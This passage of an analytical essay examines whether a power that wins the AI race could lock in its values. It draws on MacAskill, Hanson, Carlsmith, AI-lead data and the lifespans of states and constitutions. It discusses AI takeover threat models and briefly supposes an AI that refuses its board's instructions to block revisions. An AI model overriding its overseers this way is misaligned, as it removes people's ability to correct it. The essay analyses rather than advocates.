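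Many people may not want the advice of their wiser selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment. Most people would still buy the present. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligent advice alone would make a ruler's values converge with anyone else's.

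### What convergence implies about who wins

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities. The table gives their implications if the winner reflects under good conditions and acts on the result.

| Who converges | Does it matter which humans win? | Does it matter whether humans or AIs win? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Humans with each other, but not with AIs | Much less | Yes |
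| A large share of humans and AIs | Much less | Much less |

Some people care enormously about whether humans or AIs control the future, but little about which humans do. Leaving aside the people an AI takeover might kill, that view relies on the middle row, where humans would converge on the same values but AIs would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that row less plausible than the other two. Shared biology seems too weak an influence to make humans agree on every detail of an ideal future. If a stronger influence, such as the arguments themselves, led all humans to the same answer, it would probably lead AIs there too.

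In the top row, the starting values decide the outcome even if none of them survives. After long reflection, the company might reject every sentence of its constitution, but a rival that started from a different text would have ended up with different values. Early decisions about how to reflect could matter just as much. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes someone who gives himself a preference to obey a religious teacher and to keep that preference. First control would then have a permanent effect, but one the founders couldn't have predicted and might have hated.

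### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Most changes in values haven't come from this kind of reflection. Hanson has recently argued that they increasingly come from drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes culture as an evolutionary process that needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and with its own random changes. He compares it to a driver who sees the road badly and reacts slowly, and so can stay on a straight road at low speed but not on a winding one at high speed.

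According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures with harmful customs, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. The environment changed slowly, with population doubling about once every thousand years. Now the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, activists deliberately change customs, and elites everywhere share much the same culture. Cultures also hardly ever die now, because the world is more peaceful and wealthier.

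Hanson thinks technology and business practices are still improving quickly, because one firm can try a new method and others can copy it. A single family can't so easily try a new norm about marriage or status, because the people around them enforce the old one. Such norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete. Without that competition, he expects them to change aimlessly or revert towards natural human tendencies such as laziness and selfishness.

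In a simple model, correction greatly limits how far values drift. Suppose a culture's values move one step each generation, with either direction equally likely. They are typically about 10 steps from where they began after 100 generations, and about 100 steps after 10,000. If something undoes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each new step, they typically stay within two or three steps of the starting point indefinitely.

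Low fertility is Hanson's main example of a harmful trend. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every 20 years, would dominate within a few centuries. At that rate, 300,000 people would become nearly ten billion after fifteen doublings, or 300 years. Hanson expects these groups to create another rich and peaceful monoculture, which would also drift.

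Hanson's fertility example supports his theory better than his other examples do. He also lists overspending on education and medicine, and over-regulation of business, but these are signs of drift only if one already agrees that the spending and regulation are excessive. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, another of his posts, objected that he uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A custom may help an idea spread, help its followers have children or help a company make money, and these goals can conflict.

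If Hanson is right, a company that conquered the world would weaken the main process that corrects bad norms. Competition threatens a settlement by replacing the people who hold its values, but without competition those people can change. Hanson's theory, however, is about cultures losing the traits that help them survive. It doesn't predict how quickly a culture would lose the particular values its founders cared about, which may never have helped it survive.

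### Descendants who are strangers

Hanson uses the same history to question why people fear AI in particular. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he describes a "default unaligned" future in which our descendants gradually come to have very different values from ours and more power than we have. If change were fast enough, they could come into conflict with people still alive. The main differences from an AI takeover are that these descendants would be biological, would change more slowly, and might be more likely to respect the property of people they had overtaken.

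Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects to an argument in a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. On his reading, they argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and that few possible minds want anything valuable. Hanson replies that this argument would also count against any descendants who had changed through training or natural selection, including human ones. Some people answer that AI would change faster, but he doesn't see why the number of years matters if the same amount happens to the minds involved.

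People disagree about how far human values can change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts an exchange in which Katja Grace suggested that people's methods and practical aims change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay much the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows that humans are highly malleable. If Grace is right, there are limits to how far human values can drift, and those limits might not apply to AIs.

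Carlsmith answers Hanson in the essay before *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much values have changed, but grants for the sake of argument that without AI our descendants would create a world we would find worthless even after full reflection. In that case, he argues, anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to exert more control over human descendants too, and Hanson's comparison wouldn't by itself give them a reason to relax about AI.

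Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make their descendants more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone would be glad that history led to the values they hold. A future population that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflecting. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed.

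Carlsmith's reply rebuts the claim that drift is harmless, but it doesn't show that anyone could control drift safely. He admits that trying to control future people's values makes him uncomfortable. He also points out that a founder can control drift without freezing today's opinions, by leaving room for changes she would endorse on reflection. But she would still need a way to recognise those changes, and the people judging them may have drifted themselves.

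Hanson himself prefers less control. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls for people to free their artificial descendants to adapt and to choose what they become.

### Whether designed minds would drift

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies his theory to human-level AIs and brain emulations. He expects minds modelled on ours to take their norms from a culture, as we do, and to be about as prone to cultural drift as we are, after adjusting for their faster pace of life. But people could make new digital minds faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it. Poverty and war would then restore strong selection between cultures. The effect on cultural variety is less clear, because easy communication would push digital minds towards one culture, while different groups might handle the transition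 to digital life differently.

Hanson therefore thinks AI might cure cultural drift. The cure would fail if people made AI conform to human culture, because it would then drift along with us, or if they loved AIs enough to protect them from market competition. It wouldn't help the company preserve its constitution, because markets would select whatever values helped AIs compete.

The theory applies less well to an institution that stores its original AI and keeps resetting later versions to match. Hanson treats competition between cultures as the main source of correction, but resets are another. In the random-step model, a reset can undo all the accumulated drift. But it pulls values back towards the founders' intentions rather than towards whatever survives competition, so an institution could stop drifting and still become steadily worse adapted as conditions change.

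People could still cause drift by revising the constitution. Suppose the company's board rewrites a randomly chosen 2% of it every year, and the AI faithfully enforces each new version. After 50 years, only about 36% of the original wording would remain, even though no single revision looked important. Preventing this would require an AI that could refuse instructions from the board.

A reader of Hanson's post quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares present AI systems to domesticated animals because humans decide which ones reproduce. Breeders made dogs friendly, and AI developers have similar reasons to select for systems that cooperate. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to evolve selfishness automatically, but it weakens as AI systems take over designing and choosing their successors.

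Ideas could also spread among AIs without anyone building a new model. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* compares culture to a disease. A belief that destroys the community holding it stops spreading, as happened with a prophecy among the Xhosa of southern Africa. This limits how harmful beliefs can become. But a virus that spreads mainly in one species has no such limit on how deadly it can be to another. Beliefs that AIs pass to each other could likewise become very harmful to humans and keep spreading. Resetting one AI wouldn't help for long if it picked up the same beliefs again from the AIs it works with.

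### Giving up power

A ruler could also give up control on purpose. MacAskill doubts that a dictator would reflect enough to want to give it up, because moral progress often depends on open debate. He adds that people who become dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

A ruler could appoint AI advisers to argue against him, but he could also switch them off. His subjects might not correct him either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups suffering discrimination have often won better treatment by protesting and going on strike. Digital workers designed to enjoy their servitude might never complain, even if it was wrong. These arguments apply most strongly to a lone dictator. A coalition, or a company whose directors can challenge each other, might keep more of the debate that prompts people to reflect on their values.

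Almost any goal gives a ruler some reason to stay in power, because power helps to protect whatever he values. He may even think it reckless to leave, since fascists might take over later. Longer lifespans would strengthen a selfish ruler's motive, because he would have more years to enjoy his position. A ruler who is unsure of his values has a good reason to postpone irreversible decisions, but he has to remain in charge to make them later, which can limit everyone else's options.

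Someone in control might bind himself to get something in return, such as by signing an AI-enforced treaty to end an arms race. Or he might do it because he distrusts his future self. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith takes this distrust to its absurd conclusion. If even a tiny change in values would ruin the future, then reading a book or falling in love is a catastrophe, and the only person fit to rule is oneself at this exact moment.

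Great wealth might make a ruler more generous. Suppose each doubling of what he spends on himself gives him the same extra satisfaction, while each dollar he spends on others gives him the same small amount. Beyond some level of personal spending, he prefers to spend every further dollar on others. If that level is $10 million a year, he gives away nothing on an income of $10 million, 99% on an income of $1 billion, and 99.999% on an income of $1 trillion. On this model, even a ruler who cared only a little about others would spend nearly all his resources on them if he became rich enough.

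MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but they also think selfish desires don't always run out. A ruler might want endless blissful copies of himself, or more galaxies than a rival has. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so the giving comes to about 6% of earnings. They call this only weak evidence, because some billionaires may be planning to give more later, and even the richest of them is far poorer than the ruler of a solar system would be.

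Sharing resources also differs from sharing power. A ruler could give everyone a galaxy but keep control of the army. He could also hand over the army but first write rules that his successors must follow. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the long-term future in this second way. Their constitution has kept some of their liberal values influential for more than two centuries, in a modified but recognisable form. Those values would continue to guide the future if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built them into AI-enforced institutions. A ruler who wanted his influence to end would have to hand over power without such rules, and even then he would choose who received it.

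## How long technological leads have lasted, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

Whether rulers would keep their values matters only if someone gets to rule. The argument that an early lead in AI would bring dominance rests mostly on models of growth, and past technological leads offer a partial check on it. Some of those leads ended within a few years and others have lasted for decades, but few gave their holders much power over anyone else.

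### The US nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States could destroy a city with a single bomb. Some people wanted it to exploit this advantage. Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The US government proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but didn't go to war when the Soviet Union refused.

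The US atomic monopoly was militarily weak at first. According to declassified US figures, the United States had 2 atomic weapons at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 170 at the end of 1949. Specialists had to assemble the early bombs by hand, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of US officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

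The United States had few atomic bombs for most of its lead, which was almost over by the time it had many. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have been hard to justify to voters or anyone else. The Soviet Union took control of eastern Europe during these years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States responded to the blockade mainly with an airlift.

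Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so it would probably have succeeded in the early 1950s anyway. American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might last 20 years. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one less than two months later.

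The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is good evidence that a country can hold a very powerful weapon alone for years without becoming dominant. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an atomic bomb can't build more bombs, locate targets or persuade allies. Transformative AI might do all of these, which could shorten the time between its owner gaining a lead and having the means to use it.

### A lead that has lasted

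The Dutch company ASML has had a much longer monopoly. Davidson uses it as an example of a supplier the United States couldn't easily replace. It is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It shipped its first pre-production machines in 2010. Nikon and Canon had been major makers of lithography equipment, but neither brought an EUV machine to market.

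Little of ASML's lead is due to secrecy about how its machines work. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and the physics is public. The hard part is getting all the components to work together all day at a price chipmakers will pay. The machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, which must travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Cymer, an American company ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. Thousands of other firms supply parts. A competitor would have to recreate this network while ASML kept improving its machines, and then find buyers among the handful of companies that make the most advanced chips.

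Governments also protect ASML's lead. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has not allowed the company to sell EUV machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A government willing to pay almost any price for chips doesn't need a machine that could compete commercially with ASML's, so China might end the monopoly without matching ASML's technology.

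ASML's position gives it surprisingly little power, because it relies on other companies' parts and can't choose its own customers. Its lead is hard to copy because of its supply network, but that network also prevents ASML, or even the Netherlands, from easily using the lead alone.

An AI model is easier to copy than an EUV machine, since a spy only has to steal a file. But training and running the model requires chips made with ASML's EUV machines. Leads in AI models might therefore be short, while leads in AI hardware last much longer.

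### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

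If a model's chance of losing the lead were the same every week, a median lead of seven weeks would imply a weekly risk of about 10%, and a new leader would have less than a 1% chance of staying ahead for a year.

But Epoch measures how long each model led, not each company. OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days across the two. Release dates and scores in Epoch's data suggest that OpenAI also led from April to November 2025, replacing its own leading model several times. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026 it estimated the scores of the top two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, at 161.3 and 161.0, each with an uncertainty range about 11 points wide.

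In a comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. On this evidence, an American company should expect to lose its lead much sooner than the United States should, since most of the companies that overtake it are also American.

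### How far followers lag

A lead also shrinks when anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Developers of open-weight models publish the neural weights so that others can run and modify them. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since the start of the year. They measured the lag on each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

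That criterion is generous to open models. The analysis repeatedly resampled the test results to account for uncertainty, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

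*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level. It also had them attack simulated computer networks, including one that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

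The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, appears in AISI's results, in Epoch's data and in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which compares models using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Closed model compared with GLM-5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
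| AISI's shorter hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's index, using estimated scores | Gemini 3 Pro | about 7 months |

These figures can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large improvements in hacking in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match those improvements. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, suggests that open models haven't yet. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

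### What public comparisons miss

All these comparisons probably understate how far ahead the leaders are. Developers of open models may train especially hard for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts these models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some of the difference may come from faults at the outside companies that testers pay to run the models.

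A leader may also keep its best model to itself. Edwards and Emberson note that closed developers don't always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Other developers give access to only a few customers. For instance, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview before the public could, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a leader uses each new model internally for three months before release and a follower releases its models immediately, a four-month gap between their public releases means the leader is seven months ahead.

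The delay before release doesn't necessarily favour whoever leads in public. Two companies might each have an unreleased model, and outsiders couldn't tell which was better. Keeping a model private doesn't fully protect it either, since employees can change jobs and spies can steal files. But the models that companies use internally matter most to the theory that leads will grow, because they can help develop the next generation.

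### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does none of the measured work entirely by itself.

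Anthropic based the figures on internal documents and messages. It designed the measure itself, although outsiders could check it (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Checking may become easier, because the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

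Despite this change in who does the work, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because a company can automate much of its work without speeding up the slowest part of its research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it.

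Gains are also harder to find when researchers have already made the easy improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training 33 times faster. Each AI could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that humans needed about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed, to gain another 1%. The AI systems have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder.

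A leader may need more than a one-off research boost to dominate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes research more productive and leads to still better algorithms. They calculate that this loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

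Their figures imply that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which halves the computing power needed to train the same capabilities, adds about 4.5 points to the index. If productivity gains eventually produce equally large gains in efficiency, the extra capability leads to another full doubling when each point raises productivity by 15%. At 9% a point, it leads to only about 0.6 of a doubling, which leads to 0.36 of one, and so on, for an eventual total of about two and a half doublings, including the original.

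So even a feedback loop that can't sustain itself could increase a leader's advantage. If the leader used its extra money and staff to become twice as efficient as its rival, and the rival copied nothing, feedback of this strength would eventually make the leader nearly six times as efficient. But the advantage would stop growing unless the leader kept investing more than its rival.

The estimate of 9% is too uncertain to rule out self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers claim AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that suggests a fourfold gain. They think the effect has been growing recently. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.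 Their result is a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will begin in the next few years.

The supply of chips could slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If experiments are essential, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four developers to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. If labour can't easily replace it, hardware, where leads last longer, would limit how quickly anyone could pull ahead in software.

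Each round of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time, as it does in some models of superexponential growth, unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of AI took even a week to train and test, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

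### Leads before and after AGI

As in the growth models, a lead of fixed length gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster, so leads as short as today's could matter far more after AGI. The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be if there were a scale on which both sides' capability doubled at regular intervals.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
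|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 5 | 128 |

The seven-week median therefore doesn't rule out someone getting far enough ahead to dominate. Seven weeks is well short of the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought might be enough, but four months is just inside that range, and the average American lead over China, seven months, is also within it. If change came 50 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, seven months would be equivalent to about 29 years of that revolution.

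So far in frontier AI, being first hasn't been enough to stay ahead. American companies overtake each other within weeks or months, and open models reproduce many of their capabilities within a year. Anyone who expects the first company to reach AGI to keep its lead therefore has to explain what would change. The company might stop selling its best models, AI might speed up the company's research enough to outweigh copying by rivals, or governments might restrict rivals' access to chips.

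Each of these could also help followers in some circumstances. A company that stopped selling its models would lose income it might need for chips, and rivals could use their own AI to speed up copying. Export controls could protect a country's lead without helping any particular company within it. Present leads are better evidence that a country or alliance could stay ahead for several years than that one company could, since the United States has led throughout the period Epoch covers. But American companies developed these models while competing with each other, and merging them to protect the national lead might remove some of the competition that produced it.

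## How long states, constitutions and beliefs have lasted

A country or company that used its lead in AI to become dominant would still have to stay dominant. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of losing power could be no more than 0.00007% a year. Researchers' records of how long past states, constitutions and rulers lasted give yearly risks to compare with that figure.

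### States and empires

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues studied 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, using a method from medical research that measures how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result from a second database of 291 societies. An average life of about 200 years means that roughly 0.5% of existing states ended in a typical year.

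The early rise fits Hanson's suggestion that institutions rot. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. The team suggest that inequality and environmental damage may explain why older states are more fragile, but they haven't tested this.

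Other studies find that an empire's risk of ending does not rise with age. Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fitted a constant risk, with an average life of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in 168 empires spanning five thousand years. Their average life was 298 years, which implies a risk of 0.34% a year. An empire that had already lasted 500 years was no safer than a new one. Ciliberti's test can't settle the disagreement, because he took the average for his curve from the same data he tested it on, which makes a good fit easier, and because 168 lifetimes may be too few to reveal a moderate rise in risk.

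MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a risk that keeps falling, and neither pattern shows that. Some writers do expect that the longer a human institution has survived, the more years it has left. *Theories and Models* traces this idea to a joke about television comedians. Ciliberti's data provide slight evidence for it, because two of his 168 entries, the Pandyan dynasty in India and Elam in Iran, lasted around 2,000 years, when a constant risk would predict about 0.2 such cases. But Kemp (2024) left Elam out of the database behind the 324 states, which is documented in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, because its dates or its status as a state were too doubtful.

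Kemp also warns that the end of a state can mean different things. His database counts total collapse as an end, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire, although its rulers converted from paganism to Christianity. So a state's lifespan is a poor measure of how long its values last, and can understate or overstate it.

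### Constitutions

National constitutions fail much sooner than states. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutional systems that independent countries adopted between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. Half of all constitutions fail by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The failure rate is therefore nearly 4% a year up to age 18 and about 3% a year from then until 50.

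In a blog post, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins gives lower figures from the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. In these figures, a constitution's risk of ending peaks at 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to 2% by age 50. These rates are hard to reconcile with the book's finding that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, because about 59% would last that long even if the risk stayed at its 2.7% peak. On either set of figures, the risk falls with age, but far too slowly for escape velocity. If it halved each time a constitution's age doubled, it would fall from 2.7% at age 15 to about 0.8% at age 50, rather than 2%.

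Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is a head of government who wants more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. A constitution is more likely to survive such a president if other people defend its limits or if he can amend it legally. The Local reports that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. It also reports that Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has lasted 200 years because Norwegians can easily change it. Constitutions that last tend to be ones people can change, which is a problem for a founder who wants hers to stay the same.

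A country's constitution and its regime can also change independently. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844 while remaining consistently authoritarian, according to Elkins and colleagues' data. Chile kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with large amendments, after it became a democracy.

### Rulers

Anders Sandberg estimates, using a statistical model of political leaders, that abolishing ageing would give dictators about four more years in power. The average dictator in his data rules for about 12 years, so abolishing ageing would reduce the yearly risk of losing power only from about 8% to 6%. Most dictators lose power to people close to them long before old age would have removed them. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* found a comparable risk for Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911, whose reigns ended at a constant rate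 with a half-life of 10 years.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks ageing matters much more. He had put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast's 2018 interview with Sandberg. Over the 65 years between Stalin's death and the interview, that implies a risk of about 0.3% a year that his rule would end. At 6% a year, the chance that he would still be ruling would be under 2%.

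Stalin was not an average dictator, though. Sandberg himself says that a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first and declines as he gets rid of his competitors. If 2% of dictators could have held power for a thousand years had they lived that long, an average would barely show it, and nobody could identify them from past records because they would all have died of old age. Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Better medicine might explain this, but so might better methods of holding on to power, which would be more worrying.

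| What lasted | Typical life | Risk per year | Cut in risk needed for an even chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 empires | 298 years on average | 0.34% | about 5,000-fold |
| 324 pre-modern states | about 200 years on average | 0.5% | about 7,000-fold |
| 792 national constitutions | half fail by 18 years | about 4% | about 55,000-fold |
| Dictators, if they didn't age | about 16 years on average | 6% | about 90,000-fold |
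| Chinese emperors | half of reigns end within 10 years | about 7% | about 100,000-fold |
| Dictators | about 12 years on average | 8% | about 120,000-fold |

Mistakes in the data hardly affect this comparison. Even if empires really lasted 1,000 years on average, their yearly risk of ending would still be more than 1,000 times too high.

### Values that outlived their founders

Some beliefs have lasted far longer than any of these governments. In 221 BC, the state of Qin defeated its last rival and became the first to rule a unified China. Its rulers favoured legalism, a philosophy of harsh punishments and a strong state, and suppressed competing schools of thought. The dynasty fell 15 years later, and Confucianism took legalism's place. A Happier World, a video series about MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, calls Confucianism a great example of value lock-in, because every later dynasty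 embraced it until the last one ended in 1912. Over the same period, no dynasty lasted much more than 300 years, according to Washington State University.

Qin's example doesn't support the view that the first winner chooses which values last. Qin won completely, but the values that lasted came from a school it had tried to suppress. Qin's most durable legacy was a unified empire with a central bureaucracy, which later emperors could use to spread their own doctrine.

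Confucianism also changed. From the fourteenth century until 1905, candidates for government office generally had to learn Zhu Xi's interpretation of the classics. Zhu Xi lived more than 1,600 years after Confucius and combined Confucius's ethics with a theory of the cosmos that was partly a response to Buddhism. The communist government later suppressed Confucianism, but it is now reviving. Confucius's name and sayings have survived throughout, though officials may have used them in ways he would not have recognised.

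The world religions have been even better at preserving texts. Christians settled which books belonged in the New Testament by about the end of the fourth century. The medieval Church used the Bible to condemn lending money at interest, which the modern Church accepts, and Americans quoted it both for and against slavery. These religions are also the survivors of a much larger group. Manichaeism, which once had followers from the Roman Empire to China, has practically disappeared.

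The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire frequently so that the dead would not rule the living, but the public soon came to revere this one, as Elkins told the University of Illinois. The founders' compromise over slavery ended in a civil war. The Constitution's interpretation has changed more than its text. In 1896, the Supreme Court held that the guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same guarantee forbade segregated schools. An AI that enforced the drafters' interpretation could prevent such changes, but Elkins and colleagues expect reinterpretation by courts to help constitutions survive.

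The political systems that the victors imposed on Germany and Japan after 1945 are closer to what the winner of an AI race might attempt. American officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week, and Japan then went more than 75 years without amending it. In it, Japan renounces war and pledges never to maintain armed forces, but successive governments have interpreted the text to allow a large military for self-defence. West Germany's politicians wrote their own constitution under Allied supervision. Germans have since amended it dozens of times but have kept its commitments to democracy and human dignity, which it protects from amendment.

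The successes in West Germany and Japan are not typical of imposed political systems. The system the Soviet Union imposed on East Germany collapsed soon after Moscow became unwilling to defend it. Afghanistan's American-backed constitution of 2004 ended when the Taliban returned in 2021. Elkins and colleagues count 89 foreign occupations, 42 of them associated with a new constitution, and expected such constitutions to be fragile because fewer local people had a say in them. West Germany and Japan also grew rich and needed American protection from the Soviet Union, so their citizens had their own reasons to keep the systems the victors had given them. And 80 years is not long by the standards of this evidence, since about three-quarters of empires last that long on Ciliberti's curve.

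### Traces of vanished institutions

Economists have looked for subtler effects that might outlast both an institution and its defenders. Melissa Dell (2010) compared Peruvian districts on either side of the boundary of the mita, the forced mine labour that Spain imposed from 1573 to 1812. Households in districts that had supplied the labour still consumed about a quarter less. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that German towns whose residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death gave more votes to the Nazi party in 1928. The link was weaker in towns with a history of long-distance trade.

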